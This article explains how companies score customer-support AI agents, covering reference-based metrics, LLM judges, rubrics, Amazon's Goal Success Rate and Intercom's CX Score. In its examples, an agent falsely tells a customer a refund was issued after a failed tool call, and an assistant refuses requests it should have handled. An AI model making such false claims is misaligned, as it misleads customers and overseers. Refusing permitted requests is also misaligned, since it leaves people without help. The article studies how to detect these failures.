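### A perfect reply with no refund behind it

Suppose the kettle agent writes "your refund of 40 dollars has been issued", exactly as in the reference. BLEU and token F1 are both 1.0, even if the tool call failed and the customer received no money.

Even a better comparison between the reply and the reference cannot show whether a goal was reached. Two conversations can have exactly the same words when only one has a refund in the records. A metric that takes only the reply and the reference as input must give both the same score, because its input is the same. This is true for any number of references, and whether the metric compares spellings or meanings. Averaging doesn't help either. If two agents write identical replies but one agent's payments fail 30% of the time, their average scores will be identical, even over a million conversations.

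An agent's words are still evidence of what it did. If agents that report a refund have nearly always made one, a reply that matches the reference makes a refund more likely. The strength of this evidence depends on how often agents make false claims, which a company can only find out by checking its records.

A company could also add the agent's tool calls and their results to the text and compare them with the correct ones. That would catch the failed refund, but checking records doesn't require an overlap score.

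Some goals can be judged from the text alone. If a customer only wants to know how long they have to return a kettle, a correct answer achieves the goal, and nothing has to change in a database. Word overlap can still misjudge that answer. An LLM judge that reads only the transcript can't tell the two refund conversations apart either.

### Conversations without a reference

When a real customer opens a chat, nobody has written the correct replies in advance. Even with simulated users, Cheng and colleagues could not calculate BLEU once the user could respond freely, because they had no reference texts. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* also reports only inform and success rates for such conversations.

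If a shop's staff wrote references afterwards, they would have to read each conversation to know what a good reply was, and by then they could simply record whether the agent had given one. The shop could instead calculate BLEU on stored conversations before launching a new agent and hope the result carries over to live conversations. This is the best use of averaging, but it brings back the problem of fixed user turns, and the ten-system comparison by Ji and colleagues gave discouraging results for this approach.

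Another option is a metric that needs no reference. Ji and colleagues tested one called FED, which uses a language model to estimate how likely the user is to reply with a compliment or a complaint such as "Stop repeating yourself!" Its scores for the ten systems had a correlation of 0.59 with people's overall ratings and 0.84 with their ratings of repetitiveness. However, the overall correlation for USR, another metric that needs no reference, was −0.23, so not all such metrics are good.

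Airbnb's customer support team has moved away from similarity scores. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notes for Airbnb's support staff while a case is still in progress. The team kept BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, only as a supplementary measure because they needed to know whether the notes were accurate and useful for the task. They also found support cases too complex to have a single correct summary.

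The team relies mainly on an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers yes-or-no questions such as whether a note covers the customer's problem and whether it is true to the conversation. They compared the judge with human annotators on 522 cases, using an expert's labels as the correct answers. On truthfulness, the judge had an F1 of 0.53 and the annotators 0.39. Both scores are low, but the judge and the annotators were assessing what the team cared about, which BERTScore does not measure.

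These were notes for staff, so the case is only indirect evidence about replies to customers. But similarity to a reference should, if anything, work better for notes, because a note has to record what happened and so leaves less freedom than a reply does. To find out whether the system helped in practice, the team also measured the time staff spent on each case and customers' Net Promoter Scores. The time fell by 3%, and the scores showed no clear change.

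## How a language model scores a conversation

An LLM judge can score a conversation without a reference text. A company sends the model a prompt that contains the conversation, some criteria and the required answer format, such as a number from 1 to 5. A program then reads the answer and usually combines it with others, for example into a monthly average. The company's choices at each step can change the result as much as its choice of model does.

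### What the judge receives

A judge can't check anything that the company leaves out of its prompt. In the tests at Dialpad, Laskar and colleagues gave their judges:

- the agent's own instructions, including the company's policy
- the customer's goal and the criteria for success
- the list of tools the agent could use
- the full conversation, with tool calls and their results
- the findings of an automatic check on the agent's use of tools

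In the kettle case, the policy would show whether a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund, and the tool result would show whether the payment went through. A judge that saw only the chat would have to guess both.

The Dialpad prompt also tells the judge not to blame the agent for missing information it never had. Suppose the kettle shop changed its refund policy that morning and nobody updated the agent's instructions. If the agent follows the old policy, the judge should mark the task as failed but shouldn't lower its score on following procedure. The prompt separates tool errors from false claims. If the refund tool returns an error, that is a problem with tool use, and it becomes a "hallucinated action" only if the agent then tells the customer it has paid the refund.

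### The rubric and the verdict

The rubric lists what the judge should look for and the scale to use. In Laskar and colleagues' rubric, the judge first labels the outcome: success, partial success, failure, a correct transfer to a person, or a correct statement that the agent can't help. It then gives scores from 1 to 5 for following the procedure, using tools correctly, respecting rules on matters such as private data, communicating well, and taking a reasonable number of turns. It also flags any hallucinated action.

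A program, not the judge, decides whether the conversation passes, using a fixed rule. To pass, the conversation must end in a success, a correct transfer or a correct statement that the agent can't help. It also needs at least a 4 for both procedure and rules, no hallucinated action, and no serious failure in the automatic check. The scores for tool use, communication and number of turns don't count. A kettle agent that asks for the order number twice could therefore pass, as long as the repetition doesn't bring its procedure score below 4. Because the program applies the rule separately, a company can change its standard later without running the judge again.

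Written criteria make a large difference to the scores. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models score answers to tasks such as reasoning and following instructions, and measured how well the scores correlated with human ones. They then removed parts of the prompt:

| The judge's prompt includes | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.67 | 0.64 |
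| Reference answer only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Criteria only | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Live support chats have no reference answer, so only the last two rows apply to the kettle shop. Without a reference, removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.15, twice the drop with a reference. Describing only scores 1 and 5 in the criteria worked about as well as describing all five. That may not hold for support conversations, which are longer than these single answers and can be mediocre in more ways.

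The verdict itself can take several forms:

| Form | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "4 out of 5" | What the judge means by a 4 |
| Label | "Resolved" | How close the call was |
| Checklist | "Did the agent state the right amount? Yes" | Anything not on the list |
| Pairwise choice | "Conversation A is better than B" | Whether either one succeeded |

Pairwise judging suits a shop that is choosing between two versions of its agent, although the order in which the judge receives the two conversations can affect its choice. Pairwise judging is less useful for monitoring live conversations, because the shop needs to know how many customers got their refunds.

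A company can also combine these forms by giving a model a checklist to use when it compares two responses. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 pairs of chatbot responses. A model, sometimes GPT-4 itself, had written one response in each pair to suit preferences the user had expressed. Without guidance, GPT-4 often chose the other response. When the researchers added the user's preferences as a checklist, it chose the tailored response more than 70% of the time if GPT-4 had written it, and about half the time if a smaller model had. The checklist and the tailored responses came from the same summary of preferences, so this is good evidence that a judge will apply a checklist but much weaker evidence that the checklist is right.

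### Reasoning and repeated scoring

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so reasoning can affect the verdict only if the model writes it first. The prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) asks for a verdict, then a confidence level, then a one-sentence reason. That reason may help a person who reviews the verdict, but it cannot improve the verdict itself.

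Asking the model to reason before it scores seems to help mainly when the instructions are poor. In Yamauchi and colleagues' study, when GPT-4o was given criteria and a reference answer, its correlation with human scores was 0.67 with reasoning and 0.66 without. When it was given neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.49.

G-Eval, an early and influential design, used reasoning in a different way. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-4 turn the criteria into a list of evaluation steps, then follow those steps and fill in a form with a score. They found that models nearly always gave whole numbers and often favoured one of them, such as 3, which left many texts tied. Their solution was to weight each possible score by its probability:

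score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

If the judge has a 30% chance of giving the kettle conversation a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, the score is 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking for each score 20 times and counting the answers.

On news summaries, weighting raised the average correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, and the generated steps helped by about the same amount. Researchers still use the method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, applies it to scores from 0 to 100.

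A simpler method is to ask the model several times and average its scores. Yamauchi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.67 by averaging five GPT-4o scores, compared with 0.64 using only the model's most likely answer. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as misreading the refund policy.

### Amazon's Goal Success Rate

A support session can contain several requests, each spread over several turns, so a company also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete method. They developed it at Amazon for AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions on topics such as expenses and IT and can carry out tasks such as booking leave.

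The method first splits each session into goals. A turn is one message from the employee and AIDA's reply. For each turn, a judge decides whether the employee has started on something new. The first turn always starts a goal, and each goal continues until the next one begins. If an employee asks about the travel policy, asks a follow-up question and then requests a translation, the session has three turns and two goals.

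The judge next marks each turn as a success or failure, based on AIDA's reply and on what the employee wrote afterwards. A goal succeeds only if all its turns do. If AIDA misunderstands a question and answers correctly once the employee rephrases it, the goal has failed, because Piskala and colleagues want to count only conversations that went smoothly from the start. With K goals in total, and G equal to 1 for a goal that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, the Goal Success Rate is:

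GSR = 100% × (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) / K

Each failed goal also gets one of seven causes, taken from its earliest failed turn. In a sample of 1,915 goals, 1,488 succeeded, for a GSR of 77.7%. The other 427 broke down as follows:

| Cause | What AIDA did | Failed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Found no relevant information | 164 |
| Language understanding | Misunderstood the request | 116 |
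| Incorrect retrieval | Found the wrong information | 70 |
| System error | Timed out or stopped mid-reply | 43 |
| Refusal | Declined a request it should have handled | 17 |
| Incorrect routing | Sent the request to the wrong department's system | 17, together with the next row |
| Unsupported request | Received a request outside its scope | |

The totals are more trustworthy than the breakdown by cause. In the judge's prompt printed in the paper, the code E4 means that AIDA misunderstood the request, but in the results it means that AIDA found no information. Three other codes also differ. This may be only an error in the write-up, but if the team used the printed prompt and didn't convert the codes, some of the counts are listed under the wrong causes.

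Three models judge each conversation separately. Each gives its reasoning before its verdict, and the majority verdict stands. Using more than one model makes sense because the pass rate can depend heavily on the judge. When Laskar and colleagues had five models judge the same conversations by GPT-5.4, using the same rubric and pass rule, the pass rate ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge to 58.6% with Google's Gemma 4.

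Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each get 10% of labels wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. In practice their errors are likely to overlap because all three read the same text. If the kettle agent falsely reports a refund and the tool results are missing from the prompt, all three could easily make the same mistake.

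If all three models disagree, a human expert decides the case using the company's written procedures. But a turn can only be a success or a failure, so at least two of the three models always agree on which it was. The expert would therefore settle only disagreements about the cause of a failure.

Piskala and colleagues found that the models' labels matched those of human experts in about 75% of cases. The rest had at least one disagreement about where a goal began, whether a turn succeeded or why it failed. Disagreements about goals or turns affected 13% of conversations, and disagreements about causes of failure affected 17%. The researchers attribute the disagreements to unclear instructions, which confused both people and models in unusual cases. They also warn that the method may miss convincing but false answers. An employee who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, so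 the next message gives the judge no hint of the error.

According to the body of the paper, GSR rose from 64% in February to 78% in April 2025, after the team improved AIDA's models, sources and question routing. The abstract gives a rise from 63% to 79% over six months. The most natural explanation is that AIDA improved, but the team also refined the judging process over time, which could account for part of the rise.

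### One conversation under three rules

Piskala and colleagues mention two alternatives to their strict rule. One counts a goal as successful if its last turn succeeded, and the other gives fractional credit for the share of successful turns. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the kettle conversation goes like this:

1. The customer reports the crack and asks for a refund. The agent asks for the order number. (Success)
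2. The customer gives the number. The agent asks for it again. (Failure)
3. The customer repeats it. The agent makes the payment and says so. (Success)
4. The customer asks when the money will arrive. The agent gives the correct date. (Success)

In a second conversation, the agent handles the first three turns well but wrongly refuses the refund in the fourth. Assume that the judge labels every turn in both conversations correctly:

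| Rule | Refund paid after a repeated question | Refund wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn must succeed | 0 | 0 |
| Last turn must succeed | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional credit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first conversation scores 0, 0.75 or 1, even though the judge made no mistakes. If all the shop's conversations were like it, the shop could report a success rate of 0%, 75% or 100%.

Only the last-turn rule separates the customer who got the refund from the one who didn't. But if the customer who didn't gives up and writes "never mind, thanks", and the agent replies "you're welcome", the last turn counts as a success. The strict rule suits a company that wants to find every conversation with some friction. Fractional credit shows how often individual replies go wrong, but it treats a repeated question and a refused refund as equally serious.

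How the judge divides the session into goals also affects the score. If it treats the question about the arrival date as a new goal, the first conversation contains one failed goal and one successful one. Under the strict rule, the conversation's GSR then rises from 0% to 50%.

The strict rule also makes longer conversations look worse. If each turn succeeds independently with probability p, a goal with n turns succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 82% of its turns right would then succeed on 82% of one-turn goals, 67% of two-turn goals and 37% of five-turn goals. AIDA's GSR was 66% for goals with more than one turn. Piskala and colleagues take this as a sign that AIDA struggles with complex conversations, which may well be true, but the rule alone could produce a drop of about this size.

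### Rubrics drawn from users' reactions

Laskar and colleagues wrote their own rubric. A company can instead try to learn its criteria from conversations that users liked or disliked. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, argue that criteria which people write in advance may not match how users of a particular system express themselves. Their method, SPUR, starts with conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and has three steps:

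1. GPT-4 reads each conversation, along with the user's rating, and lists up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these signs into two short rubrics, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. It works through them in batches and updates the rubric after each batch, because the full list is too long for one prompt.
3. GPT-4 uses the finished rubrics to score new conversations.

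Microsoft has used SPUR on its assistant Copilot. Shi and colleagues used a slightly modified version of SPUR's rubrics. Its nine criteria for satisfaction include gratitude, praise and a positive ending, and its nine criteria for dissatisfaction include requests for revision, factual errors and insufficient detail.

Most of these criteria rely on the user reacting in writing, and most users don't. Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 13% of 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. A reaction can also be mistaken. If the kettle customer writes "great, thank you!" after being falsely told of a refund, the conversation still meets the criterion for gratitude.

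PRAISE, a later method introduced in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), tests each criterion before adopting it. GPT-4 proposes criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and GPT-3.5 writes five messages that would fit each one. A program measures how similar these messages are to what real users wrote, and a simple statistical model uses the similarities to predict whether each user was satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral.

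The program keeps a criterion if it improves predictions on conversations set aside for testing. It gives GPT-4 the lists of useful and useless criteria before asking for more, and if progress stalls, it becomes more likely to ask for unusual ideas. Once the criteria are final, scoring a new message costs very little because it doesn't require a large language model.

Kim and colleagues compared PRAISE with SPUR and with plain prompting, in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 simply receives an instruction to rate satisfaction, sometimes with a few examples. They used three collections of conversations: MultiWOZ, the similar SGD, and ReDial, which contains movie recommendations. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for the three labels:

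| Method | MultiWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SPUR | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| PRAISE | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

With plain prompting, GPT-4 labelled 46% to 54% of messages correctly, only about 4 to 5 percentage points more than it would have by always answering "satisfied". Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better. PRAISE also had a large advantage because it learned from thousands of labelled messages, while GPT-4 had three examples. The result suggests that a model needs to learn how a particular group of annotators uses the labels. It is weak evidence about SPUR, which was designed for whole conversations and two labels.

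An example in Kim and colleagues' paper shows a risk of judging satisfaction this way. An assistant tells a user that the dates they want are not available and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. PRAISE predicts that the user is satisfied, mainly because of the thanks. The user may have been happy with the service, but they did not get what they wanted.

### Intercom's CX Score

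Intercom's CX Score is a commercial example of an LLM judge at work on customer experience. In late 2025, as Intercom's *More context, more confidence* (2025) explains, the company expanded the criteria beyond resolution, sentiment and service quality. Sher, in *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score*, lists six things that the system now rates:

- the quality of the AI agent's answers
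- the quality of human staff's answers
- how much effort the customer had to make
- any strong emotion the customer expressed
- praise or criticism of the product or service
- praise or criticism of company policy

The system rates each of these separately and marks it neutral when there is no clear evidence. It then gives the conversation an overall rating from 1 to 5, with a short explanation. A company's CX Score is the percentage of rated conversations that got a 4 or 5. Because the list includes products and policies, the score can fall even when the support was good. If the kettle shop's agent correctly refuses a refund and the customer complains about the policy, the complaint counts against the conversation.

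Intercom's *CX Score* (2026) reports that, to test the system, experienced support staff labelled thousands of real conversations, with two reviewers for each where possible, and settled their disagreements. Intercom then required an F1 above 0.8 against these labels. It defines precision as how often people agree when the system flags a negative experience. This suggests that the F1 formula treats "negative" as the positive label, which is more useful for finding failures. If precision and recall were both 0.8, F1 would also be 0.8, but one in five flagged conversations would be a false alarm and the system would miss one in five of the bad ones.

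Intercom's published account omits the F1 that the system achieved, the labelled conversations, the prompt and the reviewers' agreement rate. It also leaves unclear whether the 0.8 applies to the six separate ratings or to the overall one. Sher says that the system partly relies on language models from other companies, but doesn't name them. He also says there is "no hidden formula or weighting" because the model considers all the clear signals together. This makes the overall rating harder for an outsider to reproduce than a weighted average would be. Customers can read the explanation for each of their own conversations, which helps them find individual mistakes but doesn't give them the error rate.

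The 2025 update also shows how much the definition of a positive rating can affect the score. In *Improvements to CX score calculation* (2026), a thread on Intercom's user forum, one customer reports that their company's average fell from 91.7% to about 65% around the time of the update. After speaking to an Intercom representative, the customer explained that a rating of 3 had counted as positive before the update but no longer did. That change could account for the whole drop. If 65 of 100 conversations get a 4 or 5 and another 27 get a 3, the score is 92% under the old rule and 65% under the new one.

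This is one customer's account, and the update also changed other things, including the criteria and the number of short conversations that get a rating. The customer had noticed that conversations tended to get a 3 when people left without replying, and suspected that many of those people had found what they needed. Intercom told customers that the one-time shift in scores did not mean their support had got worse.

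## How closely judges agree with human raters

Intercom required its scoring system to match support staff's labels with an F1 above 0.8. Researchers who compare an LLM judge with human raters usually report another measure, such as percent agreement, Cohen's kappa or a correlation. The same judge can do very well on one of these measures and very poorly on another.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of conversations that the judge and the human raters label the same way. Suppose human raters label 90 of the kettle shop's 100 conversations good, and the judge labels all 100 good. They agree on 90%, but the judge has missed all 10 bad conversations. A program that labeled every conversation good without reading it would get the same score.

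Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random, each in its usual proportions. In the example, both sides say "good" with probability 0.9 × 1 and "bad" with probability 0.1 × 0, so pₑ is 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

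The judge in the earlier F1 example does better. It agreed with the human raters on 86 of 100 conversations. It marked 86 conversations as resolved, while the raters marked 80, which gives a pₑ of 0.716 and a kappa of 0.51. Gupta and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.8 as high.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly labels 90% of the good conversations and 90% of the bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the conversations are bad, but only 0.43 if 5% are bad. Two companies with very different failure rates therefore can't learn much by comparing their judges' kappas.

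Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with scales as well as labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same conversation, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, regardless of conversation. For numerical scores, disagreement can be the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

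Unlike Spearman's correlation, alpha also penalises a judge that always scores one point too low. Both rows of this table show such a judge on four conversations:

| Human scores | Judge's scores | Spearman | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 0.13 |

Alpha is much lower in the second row because the conversations barely differ, so one point is a large error by comparison.

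Two models can correlate equally well with human ratings but differ in how close their scores are to them. Ng and colleagues compared several models' scores with human ratings of how well an agent handled the complaint process. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.79 and 0.78. But on the five-point scale, GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 0.38 points and Llama by 0.76. Either model could help a shop rank its agents, but Llama would be a poor choice for estimating the scores people would give them.

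### The human ceiling

Human raters disagree with each other, so a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. Its agreement is usually compared with the human ceiling, the rate at which human raters agree with one another. If two raters agree on 84% of conversations and a judge agrees with them on 82%, the judge is about as good as a third rater.

A judge can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for the agreement between raters. Suppose each rater's score is the conversation's true quality plus some random error, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.64. Both raters' errors lower that correlation. A judge that always gave the true quality would add no error of its own, so it would correlate with each rater at √0.64, or 0.80. It would correlate at 0.92 with the average of three raters, because their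 errors partly cancel out.

So a judge with a correlation of 0.70 would beat the human ceiling in this example but still fall far short of the best possible score. Researchers also commonly compare the judge with the average of several raters but compare the raters with each other one at a time, which unfairly favors the judge.

### From MT-Bench to JUDGE-BENCH

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

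MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and role play. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. People and GPT-4 each saw two chatbots' answers and chose the better one. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from experts on these questions and used another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous chatbots on any question they like.

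The 80% therefore measures preferences between answers. No one was a customer trying to get a refund, and an answer could win without being good. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would agree with people half the time if there were no ties. In that case, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.6.

A judge that agrees well with human raters on average can also do badly in one category. In a small test on 10 maths questions, each judged with the answers in two orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 attempts. It made this kind of mistake even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately.

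*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on a much wider range of tasks. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 sets of human judgments covering more than 70,000 items, including translations, summaries, reasoning and dialogue. The models received the same instructions as the human raters, where these were available. Among the models that answered reliably, GPT-4o had the highest average agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.28 for labels and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 for graded scores.

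The spread in agreement matters more than the averages. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on a test of whether a response followed its instructions, but −0.24 on one set of safety ratings, which means its labels matched people's less often than chance would predict. Some models refused to answer sensitive questions, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random labels. Random labels would pull kappa towards zero but wouldn't normally push it so far below.

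The graded scores varied widely too. The last column of this table gives the typical correlation between one rater's scores and the raters' combined scores:

| Dataset | GPT-4o with people | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Everyday written dialogue (DailyDialog) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Phone conversations (Switchboard) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
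| Chats about assigned topics (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chats with an assigned personality (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o beat the human figure on recipes and came close on summaries. In the last two rows, GPT-4o did not agree with the human raters even though they agreed fairly well with one another, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain its low agreement. Across the datasets, every model did poorly at judging whether a text was engaging. Asking the models to reason first, or giving them examples, did not reliably help.

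Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing a judge against people on the particular task before using it. A company that knew only the average of 0.50 could not have guessed whether its task was more like the recipes or the chats. GPT-4o is now an old model and current ones may well score higher, but the advice applies whatever the average is.

### Judging whole conversations

Many of the items in JUDGE-BENCH are short. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested judges on much longer material. They began with CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. The speakers then filled in a long survey, and the researchers combined their answers on enjoyment and similar topics into one success score from 0 to 1. The judges therefore had to match the speakers' own opinion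 rather than an onlooker's.

Four fairly small open models rated, from 0 to 10, each of the 1,636 conversations that had a usable score. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Qwen3.5-27B, where a number before "B" gives the size in billions of parameters. Three could take either the recording or a transcript, while Qwen3.5 took only the transcript.

The researchers also used the ratings to predict which of two conversations had gone better. In the easy version, one conversation came from the 91 most successful and the other from the 35 least successful. In the general version, the two scores only had to differ by more than 0.1. The table shows one version of each model, along with a rule that always chooses the longer conversation:

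| Judge | Correlation with speakers | Extreme pairs | General pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, recording | 0.32 | 93.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 0.28 | 90.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 0.24 | 94.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, transcript | 0.24 | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Longer conversation wins | – | 83.2% | 61.3% |

The best correlation was 0.32, which is weak. Three of the judges were right on at least 90% of the extreme pairs, but this is weak evidence for LLM judges because the longer conversation was the better one in 83.2% of those pairs, and 92% of all the conversations belonged to neither extreme. On general pairs, the best judge was only about five percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer conversation. These results slightly overstate how well the judges agree with human raters, because the paper reports the most successful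 prompt for each model.

The second test is closer to customer service. The Voice Arena Goal Dataset contains 200 phone calls in which a person books a flight for two people or moves one passenger to another flight. For each of 40 tasks, callers spoke once to a human agent and once to each of four AI systems. Human raters, four per task on average, compared the calls in pairs and chose which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human. The researchers treated the majority vote as the right answer and left out ties.

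| Judge | Task success | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Shorter call wins | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, recording | 49.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, recording | 38.4% | 37.9% |

In the table's figures, no judge beat the "shorter is better" rule on task success. Qwen2.5's 64.7% is effectively a tie with the rule, since the gap is less than one pair out of 260. That figure averages two results about 17 percentage points apart, from transcripts by two different speech recognisers. The higher result, about 73%, beat the rule. Phi-4 beat the rule on sounding human, where its access to the audio may have helped.

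Qwen3-Omni scored 38.4%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The model may have favoured long calls. Length was a good sign in CANDOR, where people who got on well kept talking, but someone who spends a long time rebooking a flight is probably having trouble. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

These results are bad news for anyone who uses a small open model to judge phone calls without further training. They say much less about the strongest current models, which Züfle and colleagues did not test. The human figures do show that the task is feasible. People who heard the same calls usually agreed about which agent had done better, so the judges can't blame the question. (The paper also describes a way to put different judges' scores on a common scale, but that leaves the order of the conversations unchanged.)

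### Averages that hide disagreement

A study from Sprinklr, which makes customer service software, used larger models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. Three trained annotators also scored the conversations, spending about half an hour on each. The "User Experience Score" given by the models was about twice the annotators' score.

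The score counts how often customers had to repeat or correct themselves, so a high number is bad. The judges therefore saw roughly twice as much trouble as the annotators did. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), who introduced the measure in *MM-tau-p²*, also call it the "User Effort Score", which is a better name.

The human figures below come from one of the three annotators, whom the study used as its baseline:

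| Average score | Telecom: human | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: human | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer repetitions and corrections | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Risky actions confirmed first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
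| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The gap in the first row doesn't depend on which annotator is used, since all three gave averages between 0.17 and 0.26. But the judges were more generous than the annotator, not harsher, about whether agents reached the goal after mishearing something.

The second row measures how often an agent asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible, such as cancelling an order. Singh and colleagues describe the human raters as stricter on safety. But the paper defines a score near 1 as safe behaviour, so in telecom the judges found many more problems than the baseline annotator, who found almost none. The other two annotators were more critical, with averages between 0.79 and 0.90, but their scores were still far from the judges' scores. Someone would have to review the individual calls to know who was right.

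The study compares only averages, so it can't show whether the judge and the annotators agree on individual conversations. Suppose an annotator marks customers as having to repeat themselves in conversations 1 to 22 out of 100, and a judge marks this in conversations 23 to 44. Both averages are 0.22, but the two disagree on all 44 of those conversations.

The correlations in the paper have the same limitation. In retail, the human and model averages for ten measures had a correlation of 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. This means that measures with a high human average tended to have a high model average. It doesn't show whether the model and the human raters agreed on individual conversations. One of the ten measures is a count of turns, which has far larger values than the rest. Without it, the published averages give correlations of about 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

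### Judges that matched or beat people

Other studies are much more favourable. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) simulated customers with different personalities talking to an AI agent about hotels and restaurants. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5-mini, read pairs of these conversations and chose the agent the customer would probably find more satisfying. For 175 of the pairs, two people recruited online made the same choice.

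| | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% (κ = 0.34) | 47.4% (κ = 0.19) |
| Without ties | 76.3% (κ = 0.53) | 65.1% (κ = 0.30) |

The judges agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Ties explain only part of this gap, which is still 11 percentage points without them. The annotators said "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. Ties were therefore more likely to cause disagreement between two annotators than between an annotator and a judge.

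The judges probably passed the human ceiling because they were steadier than individual annotators. The two annotators agreed with each other but disagreed with a judge on only seven or eight pairs, which the paper reports as less than 5% of all pairs. A fairer comparison counts only the roughly 83 pairs on which the annotators agreed, which makes the rate closer to one in ten, still a good result.

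Gemma and GPT-5-mini agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, and in those cases they matched the annotators' clear choices 83.2% of the time. A company could accept the verdict when two judges agree and send the other conversations to a person.

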